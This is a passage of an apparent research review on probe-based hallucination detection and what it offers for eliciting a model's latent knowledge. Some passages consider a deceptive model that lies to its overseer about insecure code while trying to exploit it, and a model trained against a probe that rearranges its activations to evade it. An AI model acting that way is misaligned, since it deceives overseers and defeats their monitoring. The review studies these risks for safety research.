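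Yax and colleagues compared these estimates with the model's output consistency, which measures how strongly it favours one option, right or wrong:

$$C = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log M}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i \log p_i$$

Here $M$ is the number of options and $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to option $i$. $C$ is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly across the options and 1 when it puts all of it on one option. If a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its accuracy on that question is 0.01, but its consistency is about 0.88.

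On medical questions, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Confidence was far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). When Yax and colleagues tested arithmetic-trained models on science or medical questions, confidence again followed consistency more closely.

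Their explanation is that a model can learn its track record on familiar topics, but on unfamiliar ones it can rely only on its own consistency. They suggest that errors made with high consistency may not be detectable from inside the model, because a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. This is an interpretation, and the experiment covered fairly small models that answered without reasoning first. The models also predicted their accuracy before answering, whereas a truth probe can use the activations at the answer. But if the explanation is right, training on more correctness labels would mostly improve detection on questions similar to the labelled ones, and ELK needs a method that works on very different ones.

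There is also evidence that something besides doubt carries over to new datasets. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) tested a classifier that uses a model's hidden states on six question-answering datasets it had not been trained on. The classifier beat the model's token probabilities by 0.09 AUROC, about the same as its 0.08 lead on familiar datasets. But its scores became less reliable. At a fixed threshold, the share of accepted answers that were correct fell from 95% to 88%, partly because the model got more of the new questions wrong.

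The gain from activations depends on the task. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added hidden states to a detector that already combined several signals from the output. On multiple-choice questions, this raised AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task where an error meant naming an identifier that was not in a knowledge base, the gains were at most 0.004. For Qwen, the identifier alone was enough to reach an AUROC of 0.98, which left little room for improvement.

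Activations may be most useful when an answer's wording expresses no doubt. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports that existing methods detect answers that express uncertainty better than they detect confabulations, which contain no verbal sign of doubt. Among uncertainty-based methods, those that use internal states did best on confabulations.

### Errors the model had the knowledge to avoid

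To show that a model knows the right answer despite giving a wrong one, researchers need a separate test of that knowledge. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) collected six answers to each question from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It counted the answer as known if all six were right and attributed the failure to ignorance if all six were wrong. By this test, Llama-3.1-8B knew 66% of the answers in one trivia dataset, did not know 31%, and gave a mix of right and wrong answers to the remaining questions.

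Simhi and colleagues then used different prompts to repeat the questions whose answers the models knew. For example, Llama had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and meticulously accurate responses. The models answered between 3.7% and 13.9% of these questions incorrectly, depending on the model, dataset and prompt.

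Ignorance was much more common than error despite knowledge. If we assume that a model answers wrongly whenever it is ignorant, and leave out questions with mixed results, the counts imply that about 4% to 12% of all errors occurred despite knowledge. Simhi and colleagues classed 9% to 43% of these errors as highly confident, depending on the model and the measure of certainty. Multiplying the upper ends of the two ranges shows that confident errors despite knowledge would make up at most about 5% of all errors.

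To check their sorting, they shifted the models' activations from the average for wrong answers towards the average for right ones. This adds no new facts, so it should help mainly where the right answer is already stored. On the trivia questions, it corrected about 13% to 21% of the errors made despite knowledge, compared with 5% to 7% of the errors from ignorance. The difference supports the distinction between the two kinds of error, but the intervention failed to recover most of the correct answers the models had given before.

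These errors are only a mild version of the problem in ELK, because an overseer could often get the right answer by rewording the question. But they are good evidence that probes can detect more than doubt. A linear classifier trained to separate these errors from correct answers under one type of prompt worked almost as well under the others. When Simhi and colleagues compared ways of withholding wrong answers, methods based on certainty did much worse on confident errors than on errors in general, while probes did only slightly worse.

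Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, look for knowledge that repeated questioning doesn't bring out. For each question, they collect many possible answers and pair every right answer with every wrong one. They define the model's knowledge, $K$, as the share of pairs in which a given scoring method puts the right answer higher. The score can be external, such as the probability of the answer, or internal, such as a probe's output on the activations. If the internal method gives a clearly higher $K$ than every external one, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

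One of their example questions is which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but "B58" is also a BMW engine. The candidates included two acceptable answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of an acceptable and a wrong answer. Gemma-2-9B's own probabilities put "BMW" first and ranked three of the eight pairs correctly. Asking the model whether each answer was true raised this to five. A linear probe ranked all eight correctly.

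Ranking answers to the same question tests knowledge better than marking single answers right or wrong. A model can be unsure about every answer to a hard question, and a detector that flags them all will score well on the wrong answers without containing any information about the right one. General doubt about the question doesn't help to rank one answer, such as "Volvo", above another, such as "BMW". For the same reason, Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe mostly on questions the models could answer, with a right and a wrong answer to each.

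They tested three models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. On average, $K$ was 40% higher for the probe than for the best external method, though the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. They also sampled 1,000 answers to each question. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong answer when the researchers added it to the samples.

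This is probably the closest that ordinary factual errors come to ELK. Simhi and colleagues' test would count such cases as ignorance because the model fails every time. Their figures may therefore understate how often models err despite knowing the answer. But Gekhman and colleagues deliberately chose facts that are hard to guess, so the 9% may not apply to everyday questions. The probe also had labelled training examples, which the external methods lacked. The same advantage complicated the comparisons in *Cognitive Dissonance*. It found few cases in which a probe was confidently right while the model was confidently wrong, except on one of its three datasets, but it used much older models.

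Another difficulty is that the probe can recognise a right answer but can't produce one. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when Gekhman and colleagues added the right answer wherever it was missing, but an overseer who doesn't know the answer can't do that. Orgad and colleagues used a probe to choose among 30 samples, which sometimes raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points where the model was usually wrong but occasionally right. The difficulty matters less for a yes-or-no question, such as whether the diamond is still in the vault, because the overseer can list both answers.

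### Detectors that use another model's activations

A detector that depends on what the answering model privately knows should need that model's activations. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, built a detector that doesn't need them. They studied systems that retrieve documents and ask a model to answer from them, and they counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained anything the documents didn't support.

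Rathmayr and colleagues give the documents, the question and the finished answer to a second model, the observer, which generates no text. They average its middle-layer activations over the tokens of the answer and apply a linear probe, which they trained on 15,090 answers with human labels. They tested it on 2,700 answers from six writers. The AUROC was 0.879 to 0.894 with observers of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Leaving one writer's answers out of the training data changed the AUROC by at most about 0.02.

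The observer reaches an AUROC of almost 0.9 without access to the writer's private knowledge, so a score that high is not in itself evidence that a detector reads such knowledge. In this task, the text contains everything needed to judge the answer, so any competent reader can do so by comparing it with the documents. An overseer who could rely on such a reader would face no knowledge gap. An answer can also be grounded but false, if it repeats a mistake in a document.

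Rathmayr and colleagues did not probe the writer's activations in the same test, so those activations might still add something. They did find that probing the observers' activations worked better than asking the observers whether any part of an answer lacked support, which gave AUROCs of only 0.418 to 0.728. The probe's advantage looks a little like eliciting knowledge from the observer, but the researchers tried only one prompt and did not tune it, while the probe had thousands of labelled examples.

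Questions without documents are a better test of private knowledge, and here the activations of the model that writes the answer do seem to help slightly. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly, using either that model's activations or a different model's. Across all the questions, the other model's activations usually worked about as well. Both models were right or both were wrong on roughly 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so signs that one model would struggle also helped to predict the other's errors.

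Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now had an average advantage of 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC for the three main models. The advantage was absent in the early layers and grew in later ones. They consider this consistent with each model retrieving its own memories. There was no advantage in mathematics.

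Factual questions that only one of two models can answer reflect a small knowledge gap between them, so they are a natural place to look for private knowledge. But these probes work before the model writes an answer, so they may detect that a fact is stored without detecting whether a particular statement about it is true.

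## How to tell whether a probe reads what a model believes

A hallucination detector can get a high AUROC by picking up doubt or recall, or even by reading another model's activations. A high score therefore doesn't show that a probe tracks what the model believes, and researchers need other ways to check. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions for calling an internal state a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

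They begin by explaining why the usual ways of measuring beliefs fail for language models. Suppose you pay a forecaster $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if an event happens and $1-x^2$ dollars if it doesn't, where $x$ is the probability that the forecaster announced. If the forecaster really believes the probability is $p$, the expected payment is

$$1 - p(1-x)^2 - (1-p)x^2$$

This is highest when $x = p$, so the forecaster does best by being honest. But a language model can't collect the money, and it isn't clear that the money would motivate it. Researchers can, however, read and change every number inside the model, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for beliefs there. Their conditions can be met to varying degrees, and they accept that language models may have nothing that meets them. Many hallucination experiments provide evidence about these conditions, although researchers didn't design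 the experiments around them.

### Accuracy

A probe meets the accuracy condition if it is mostly right on questions whose answers researchers know and the model should know too. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting someone who speaks an unfamiliar language. An interpreter can reasonably start by assuming that the speaker has true beliefs about whether it is raining, but not by assuming the same about monetary policy.

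The model should know the answers to the test questions, because a probe that tracks belief should repeat the model's mistakes. If the model believes Barack Obama was born in Chicago, for example, the probe should classify that claim as true. A perfect score on questions where the model has false beliefs would be evidence that the probe tracks something else.

Aiersilan's linear probes seem to meet the accuracy condition easily. They reached AUROCs of 0.997 to 0.998 on HaluEval-QA, a benchmark that pairs each question with a correct answer and a false one written by a GPT-style model. Aiersilan also put a passage with the relevant facts before each question, so the model had the evidence it needed.

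However, a much cruder signal did nearly as well. When a model processes a token, it spreads its attention over the earlier tokens, and the entropy of that spread is low if a few tokens get most of the attention. Aiersilan measured this entropy at the last token of the answer, in the model's first layer. The entropy separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.94, without any training. Aiersilan attributes this to attention concentrating on the relevant part of the passage when the passage supports the answer. The first layer comes before almost all of the model's processing, so the signal may reflect word matching more than a judgment of whether the answer is true.

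Matching words can't fully explain the probes' success, because the probes still scored at least 0.90 on three datasets without a passage, where attention entropy never exceeded 0.78. But Aiersilan didn't test how well the length or wording of the answers would do alone, and tested each probe only on the dataset it was trained on.

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) tested whether answer length explained its probes' scores. Its linear probes, applied to answers that the benchmark supplied, had an average AUROC of 0.952 across three models and three datasets. Answer length alone scored only 0.51 to 0.61, and removing its influence changed the probes' AUROC by at most 0.003. Probes trained on random labels stayed at chance, so the high scores weren't simply a result of having thousands of weights to adjust.

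The same researchers also tested a model's own answers. On 817 TruthfulQA questions, a probe for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.943 on supplied answers. The researchers then ranked the model's own answers using the direction from the average activation on supplied true answers to the average on supplied false ones. This scored 0.477, slightly worse than guessing. The pilot was small, and a difference of averages is a weaker detector than a full probe (0.834 against 0.952 in the main experiments), but the drop is still large. One possible reason is that a supplied false answer often differs from what the model was about to write, so a probe can succeed by detecting unlikely text. The model's own errors are less likely to stand out in this way, and an ELK reporter has to work on the model's own statements.

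Faulty labels can also make a detector score well. *The Illusion of Progress* found that rankings of detectors change when a model judges the answers instead of a word-overlap score. In an extreme case, for Mistral-7B on real search queries, perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is under the model that wrote it) had an AUROC of 0.852 with the overlap labels and 0.584 with the model judge. (This is a 31% drop. The paper reports 45.9% because it divides by the lower score.) The overlap labels also understated some results. For Llama on trivia questions, semantic entropy rose from 0.769 to 0.832 under the model judge.

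Showing the model five examples of the expected answer format reduced these discrepancies. For Llama, eRank's average drop shrank from 16.7% to 4.2%. The researchers suggest that some of the apparent improvement came from answers matching the references' format more closely. They also found that simple measures of answer length could rival semantic entropy. They tested detectors that need no labelled training data, but trained probes may be more vulnerable because they learn from the labels.

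Even with perfect labels, an accuracy test needs settled facts, so a probe that detects what is widely believed or easy to verify could pass it. Marks and Tegmark acknowledged this problem, and Herrmann and Levinstein also point it out.

### Coherence

Coherence requires the probe's verdicts to fit together. Rewording a sentence shouldn't change its score, and the probe should also work on sentences that combine other sentences. If the scores are probabilities, they should obey the usual rules:

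$$P(\text{not } A) = 1 - P(A)$$

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le \min(P(A), P(B))$$

$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B)$$

An overseer can check these rules without knowing any of the answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the scores for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1.

Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier found that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on negation. The original dataset had sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" but none such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once they added negated sentences, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. A probe could fail like this if it had learned whether "Paris" and "France" belong together, since adding "not" doesn't change that.

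Bao and colleagues argue that a probe's failures are due more to the model than to the probe. Their probes, trained on affirmative sentences, failed on negated ones in Llama-2-7B. They passed on four of six topics in both Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B without instruction tuning, and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The choice of probe made little difference in the more capable models, which supports their view that those models represent truth more consistently.

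They also checked whether a probe could create a truth direction that wasn't there. After they replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers, the probes' AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58 on a set of statements about animals. With the trained weights, every probe scored 1.0. The probes must therefore use something the model learned in training, though this test doesn't show that what it learned is truth.

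For Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple statements beat chance on every topic when tested on statements joined by "and" or "or", but did worse with "or" on three topics. The joined facts had all appeared in the training data, so the test shows whether the model can combine facts, not whether the probe works on new ones. The standard for success was also low, since any AUROC above 0.5 counted and a probe that ranked 55% of pairs correctly would have passed.

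A high AUROC wouldn't establish coherence either, because it compares the scores of compound sentences only with each other, not with the scores of their parts. Suppose a probe gives 0.6 to "Paris is in France", 0.6 to "Proust was French", 0.9 to every true compound of two claims and 0.7 to every false one. Its AUROC on the compounds is a perfect 1.0, but it rates "Paris is in France and Proust was French" as more probable than either half. To test coherence, researchers would need to measure how far the scores depart from the rules of probability.

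Coherence also can't identify belief by itself. Burns and colleagues built their label-free probe around the rule for negation, but Herrmann and Levinstein object that too many other properties follow the same rule. One of their examples is whether most Westerners believe a statement, since people who believe a statement usually reject its negation.

### Uniformity

A representation is uniform if the same probe can decode it in the same way on every subject. If a model represented true statements about cities along one direction and true statements about numbers along the opposite direction, its representation would still track the truth but would not be uniform. Herrmann and Levinstein include uniformity mainly because, without it, nobody would know where to look for the model's beliefs on a new subject.

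Early probes often failed on datasets they weren't trained on. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on TruthfulQA using Llama-2-7B-chat. Its accuracy was 82.3% on new TruthfulQA questions but averaged 54.4% on eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50%. They put the typical drop at 25 percentage points. Asking the model whether an answer was correct worked better on the other datasets, with 63.3% accuracy.

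Liu and colleagues then trained on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task and tested on three held-out kinds. Average accuracy rose to about 70%, compared with 65% for asking the model. For Mistral-7B, it reached 77%. The variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples, since ten examples from each worked about as well as 800. They took this as support for a universal truthfulness hyperplane, meaning a single boundary in activation space that separates true statements from false ones.

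Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained a separate probe on each of seven datasets, which covered general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics, and compared the probes' weights using cosine similarity:

$$\cos(w_1, w_2) = \frac{w_1^\top w_2}{\lVert w_1 \rVert \, \lVert w_2 \rVert}$$

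The cosine similarity of two probes is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Most pairs scored below 0.5. Probes for two sets of general-knowledge questions had a similarity above 0.7 and transferred well between those sets. Across all pairs, more similar probes tended to transfer better, with a correlation of 0.59. This fits Orgad and colleagues' finding that transfer works best between tasks that need similar skills.

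"Orthogonal" may be too strong a word for this. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in a space this large would usually have a cosine near 0.01. So even probes with fairly low similarity can be much more similar than two random directions.

Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, whose weights are mostly zero. Most pairs of probes had less than 15% overlap in the dimensions they used. The low overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because many dimensions may carry nearly the same information, and which of them a sparse probe uses is then somewhat arbitrary. When Lee and colleagues selected dimensions for sparse probes on different portions of the same data, only four of the top 20 appeared every time.

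The better evidence comes from attempts to build a probe for one task out of the others. Azizian and colleagues first trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, which lowered performance substantially. They then looked for the best probe of the form

$$\theta = \alpha_1\theta_1 + \alpha_2\theta_2 + \dots + \alpha_6\theta_6$$

where $\theta_1$ to $\theta_6$ are the weights of the other six probes. They used labels from the seventh task to choose the values of $\alpha$, but the result still fell short of a probe trained freely on that task. The six directions therefore didn't contain everything the seventh task required. A more complicated detector with 16 small networks, trained on the same six datasets, did no better than a linear probe.

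The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Liu and colleagues' probes were 70% accurate on unfamiliar tasks, which is well above chance but well below the 79% they reached when the test datasets were included in training. The probes seem to have detected something that many tasks have in common, but missed something specific to each. The two papers' results may also differ because Liu and colleagues supplied the answers, whereas Azizian and colleagues had the models write them. The pilot by Lee and colleagues suggests that this can make a large difference.

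It isn't clear whether the differences between tasks are about truth. Lee and colleagues found an average cosine of only 0.12 between the directions from different datasets, but 0.85 between those from two halves of TruthfulQA that covered different categories of question. They think the main reason is that different datasets contain different types of hallucination. But the two halves also have the same format and way of writing false answers, so we would expect their directions to be similar even if they mostly reflected quirks of the dataset.

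Poor uniformity causes practical problems for anyone who has to act on a probe's output. Azizian and colleagues tried to keep a probe from labeling 30% or more of wrong answers as correct on an unfamiliar task. With the default threshold, it mislabeled 34% of wrong answers on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. A more cautious method lowered the average to 9%, but the probe then labeled only 24% of the correct answers as correct.

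### Use

A representation meets the use condition if the model uses it as a belief when generating text. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a model recommends that someone going out in the rain take an umbrella rather than a newspaper or an apple. If researchers pushed the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the false end of the truth direction and the model then recommended the newspaper, that would be evidence that the model was using the representation.

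In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with hallucinations. They asked seven models (117 million to 7 billion parameters) 500 trivia questions each and trained probes to separate correct answers from wrong ones. They also computed the difference between the average activations for correct and wrong answers. For each question a model had got wrong, they added a multiple of this difference to one layer's activation at the last token of the prompt. They tried three positive and three negative multiples.

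Steering corrected none of the errors in any of the 42 combinations of model and setting. Changing the layer or sampling the answers more randomly didn't help. Roy and colleagues suggest that the direction may accompany hallucination without causing it, or that their intervention may have been too limited to work. They changed one layer at one position, whereas Li and colleagues made a model more truthful by intervening in several places throughout the answer.

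There are further reasons not to conclude much from the result. The probes were weak, with AUROCs from 0.58 to 0.73, and in the five larger models, the model's own confidence detected errors better than the probe did. Many of the errors must have come from a lack of knowledge (the smallest model answered only 13% of the questions correctly), and steering adds no new facts.

A correction rate of exactly zero is a little odd, since Simhi and colleagues' steering corrected a few errors even where the models seemed ignorant. Roy and colleagues don't report how often their steering changed an answer at all, so it may have had almost no effect on the output or disrupted the answers completely.

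More importantly, correcting an error is a different test from the one in the umbrella example. Orgad and colleagues suggested that a probe at the last token of the prompt may detect only whether the model is likely to succeed. If so, changing that signal wouldn't supply the right answer. The experiment is good evidence that a hallucination detector doesn't automatically provide a way to fix hallucinations, but much weaker evidence about whether models use an internal representation of truth.

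Marks and Tegmark ran a test closer to the condition. They edited a model's activations along a candidate truth direction while asking it whether statements were true, and the edits strongly affected its answers. Lee and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. Steering away from the hallucination direction gave higher accuracy than steering along any of ten random directions, and steering towards it gave lower accuracy than all ten. The total effect was 5.8 percentage points, in one model on one dataset.

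They also tried steering along the weights of a trained probe, which detects hallucinations better than the difference of averages does. This had a weaker effect with no consistent pattern. A likely reason is that a probe's weights also compensate for correlations between dimensions, so they can point away from the direction in which the activations actually differ. Failing to steer with a good detector is therefore not proof that the model ignores what it detects. (This can't explain the result of Roy and colleagues, who used a difference of averages.)

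Use would be harder to test in a model that deceives its overseer. Herrmann and Levinstein note that true beliefs help both deceivers and honest speakers, but that the two will act on them differently. A deceptive model might lie that an insecure program is safe. If researchers made it "believe" the program was safe, it might give the same report sincerely, so they would need to look for changes in other behaviour, such as whether it still tried to exploit the security hole.

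### Which checks carry over to ELK

Some of these checks still work when the overseer doesn't know the answer. The overseer can ask whether a program is safe and whether it has a security hole, reword both questions, and check whether the probe's scores are consistent. Researchers can also use steering without knowing the right answer, as long as they can predict how the model's behaviour should change. Before relying on a probe, they can run the controls that hallucination researchers have used: random labels, a model with random weights, a detector based only on length, and answers the model wrote itself.

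These checks are sound ways to reject a bad probe, but researchers apply them unevenly. For example, the near-perfect scores on HaluEval-QA were reported without a length check or a test on another dataset. A human simulator could also pass most of the checks, partly because human opinions are fairly coherent. A model trained to produce answers that people approve of might also well use a representation of what people believe, in which case steering along it would change the model's answers.

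A probe that learns from statements about cities and also works on chemistry, arithmetic and Spanish vocabulary may still fail on topics the overseer knows nothing about. Herrmann and Levinstein hope, however, that a strongly uniform representation would let researchers read a model's beliefs on questions whose answers nobody knows.

The trouble is that these tests change the topic without changing whether the overseer is right. If the overseer gets a share $e_j$ of the questions in dataset $j$ wrong, then for a human simulator

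$$\text{accuracy on dataset } j = 1 - e_j$$

Benchmark builders choose questions with settled answers, so $e_j$ is close to zero for every benchmark topic. The human simulator would therefore transfer between topics with almost no loss, and testing it on forty datasets would reveal no more than testing it on one. In the knowledge gap, $e_j$ might be large, and the overseer could not measure it.

Failure to transfer is more informative. A probe that works on trivia but not on arithmetic probably depends on something specific to trivia, so we have little reason to trust it on even less familiar questions.

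Harder questions don't necessarily solve the problem. Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on simple facts worked on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects that includes expert material, and generally did better there than probes trained on MMLU itself. But the people who wrote the answer key knew the answers, so a probe that predicts expert opinion would also do well. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their probes likely capture the overlap between fact and widely accepted belief, and that how they would perform on an AI system more intelligent than humans is an open question.

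As with mixed fitting, a decisive test needs cases where the two readings disagree, so the experimenters have to know the right answers to questions that the overseer gets wrong.

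## Tools from hallucination research and what alignment work can reuse

A hallucination detector can be useful for ELK without passing such a test. Anyone who wants to read a large model's beliefs will have to collect training data, train a probe on long and messy text, run it with little compute and act on its output. Hallucination researchers have working methods for each of these steps, and alignment researchers could reuse many of them.

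### Checking long answers by web search

Most earlier detectors worked on answers of a sentence or two. Obeso and colleagues wanted one that could flag invented details in several paragraphs of medical or legal text while the model was still writing. They built it in four steps:

1. They collected questions that tempt a model to invent things. They started from LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 questions, and added a set about ten times as large, LongFact++, on specialised topics, famous people, research citations and court cases. Each prompt asks for as many specific names, numbers and dates as possible.
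2. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, marked each name, date, citation or similar detail as supported, unsupported or impossible to decide.
3. Every token inside an unsupported or undecided detail got the label 1, and every other token got 0.
4. They trained a probe to predict these labels from the activation at each token, at a layer about 95% of the way through the model.

For example, Llama-3.1-8B wrote an account of a Supreme Court case about a police search of a mobile phone. It gave the wrong date for a shooting and named the phone's exact model. The fact-checking search found the right date but no source for the phone model, so both details counted as hallucinated.

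Labelling details in place keeps track of which tokens are wrong. Older fact-checking pipelines rewrite an answer as a list of separate claims, which loses this information. But a detail can also contain tokens that are fine. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong, and a probe shouldn't have to give "born" a high score. Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two penalties:

$$L = (1-\omega)\sum_{i} w_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i, p_i) \;+\; \omega\sum_{s}\mathrm{BCE}\big(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\big)$$

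Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a penalty that grows as the probe's output $p$ moves away from the label $y$. The first sum runs over all tokens $i$, with a weight $w_i$ of 10 inside a detail and 1 elsewhere. The second runs over details $s$ and uses only the highest score in each. If a probe gives the tokens of a false detail scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the penalty before weighting is about 4.0 in the first sum, mostly from the two low scores, and about 0.1 in the second. During training $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and later needs only one high score per false detail.

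These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model they tested. The baselines measure the model's uncertainty, either from its token probabilities or from repeated sampling:

| Test | Best baseline | Linear probe | Probe with added trainable components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers to LongFact questions | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers, not used in training | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
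| Short trivia answers | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems, not used in training | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes' advantage was largest on long answers. On trivia, token probabilities from the smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored slightly higher than a linear probe (0.94 against 0.92). The trivia test also included only questions whose five sampled answers were all correct or all incorrect, which probably made it easier. The mathematics result is more surprising, because the probe was trained on invented details in factual text. Obeso and colleagues think the probe may detect correctness more broadly, although a probe that detects doubt would also do well on mathematics.

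Asking the model worked much less well. Asking the two Llama models whether a sentence they had just written contained a hallucination gave an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.89 on trivia, but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. Fine-tuning the models to answer this question barely helped. This is perhaps the best evidence in the paper that probes can recover information that questioning doesn't.

Most of that information can also be found in another model's activations, however. Obeso and colleagues gave the text to a second model and applied a probe to its activations. The AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the AUROC on the second model's own text. Detectors built on larger models did better. All the detectors did worse on text written by larger models, possibly because that text contained true claims that the detector's model hadn't learned. If that explanation is right, a weaker overseer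 would have the same trouble judging a stronger AI's claims.

Training probes on short trivia answers wasn't a good substitute for using the expensive labels on long answers either. However many short examples they had, these probes scored about 0.10 AUROC lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers. When tested on short answers, the probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 below those trained on short ones.

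Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their detectors aren't reliable enough to deploy. In LongFact answers, the better probe on the 70-billion-parameter model caught 72% of hallucinated details while wrongly flagging 10% of supported ones. The researchers also made the model decline a question whenever any token's score passed 0.5. On a set of hard factual questions, this raised the accuracy of its answers from 28% to 50% but cut the share of questions it attempted from 76% to 19%. These rates imply that, per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 55 to 9 and right answers from about 21 to 10.

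### Probes as training rewards

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the AI interpretability company Goodfire used the LongFact++ questions to train Gemma-3-12B to hallucinate less. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training reinforces the ones that earn a high reward. Checking every attempt by web search would be slow and expensive, so they trained probes to imitate a web-search grader and used the probes' scores as rewards.

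They reused the questions but not the labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the details in about 77,000 new answers and searched twice for evidence on each detail. If the two verdicts differed, the detail counted as undecided. This produced almost 5 million labelled details, of which 65% were supported and 23% unsupported.

Two probes then monitor the model's writing. A localization probe marks where each checkable detail starts and ends, and a classification probe estimates whether the detail is false. The classification probe has to combine the activations of several tokens, and it learns how much weight to give each one:

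$$z = \sum_t a_t v_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q^\top k_t}}{\sum_{u} e^{q^\top k_u}}$$

Here $k_t$ and $v_t$ are vectors that the probe computes from the activation at token $t$, and $q$ is a vector it learns in training. (The formula leaves out a scaling factor.) A token whose $k_t$ matches $q$ gets a large weight $a_t$, and a final linear step turns $z$ into a probability. Researchers call this an attention probe. Prasad and colleagues' version runs 16 of these weightings in parallel and reached an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out examples. On text from the trained model, 85% to 88% of its flags were correct, and it detected 56% to 61% of the hallucinations.

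When the classification probe flags a detail, the model gets a separate prompt and chooses whether to keep, correct or retract it. To retract an invented citation, it might write that it doesn't know the paper and that the reader should check. Two more probes score the result, one for corrections and one for retractions. The original model also checks that the text is readable and specific, so vague or garbled text doesn't earn a reward.

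The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes text written by the model being trained. A known worry about training against a probe is that the model will learn to rearrange its activations so that the probe no longer works. With a frozen copy, the model can influence the probe only through what it writes. Prasad and colleagues found that their reward probes worked as well on the trained model's own activations, but they caution that further training might change this.

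The number of hallucinations fell by 58%. The averages below come from their detailed results over three runs:

| Stage | Unsupported details per answer | Part of the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| After training | 15.8 | 10 points |
| With corrections and retractions inserted as the model writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After crediting the details it fixed or withdrew | 7.4 | 13 points |

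The last row is a net figure. The model fixed or withdrew about 3.1 wrong details per answer, but it also changed about 0.9 that had been correct. The number of checkable details stayed about the same after training, so the 10-point improvement didn't come from the model saying less.

The largest part of the reduction comes from how the insertions affect the rest of the answer. Once a correction is in the text, the model avoids building on the error and may become more careful in general. Much of this reduction needs no training. Goodfire's blog post *Features as Rewards* reports that the original model achieved a 24.9% reduction of this kind with the same monitor. The headline figure is therefore good evidence for monitoring, but weaker evidence for using probes as rewards.

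Training also made the model follow the probe's flags. The original model kept 29% to 44% of the correct details that the probe had wrongly flagged, whereas the trained model kept essentially none. We would expect this, because keeping a flagged detail earned no reward. But it means the trained model no longer serves as a check on the probe's mistakes.

The probes did add something the model couldn't supply in words. Prasad and colleagues had the original model write 256 attempts to fix or withdraw each flagged detail, then chose one. When they used the probes to choose, about 34% of the hallucinations were fixed or properly withdrawn, compared with 22% when the model graded its own attempts.

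They estimate that scoring the first 300 training steps with Gemini and web search would have cost about $344,000, roughly 90 times the $3,818 for their own method. The $3,818 leaves out the cost of the labels. Checking 5 million details twice in batches of ten takes about a million requests, and grading the corrections and retractions took another 660,000. At the 3.5 cents per request that they assume for Gemini, labelling would cost about $58,000. With labelling included, Gemini and web search would cost roughly five to six times as much as their method on a first run, though later runs could reuse the probes.

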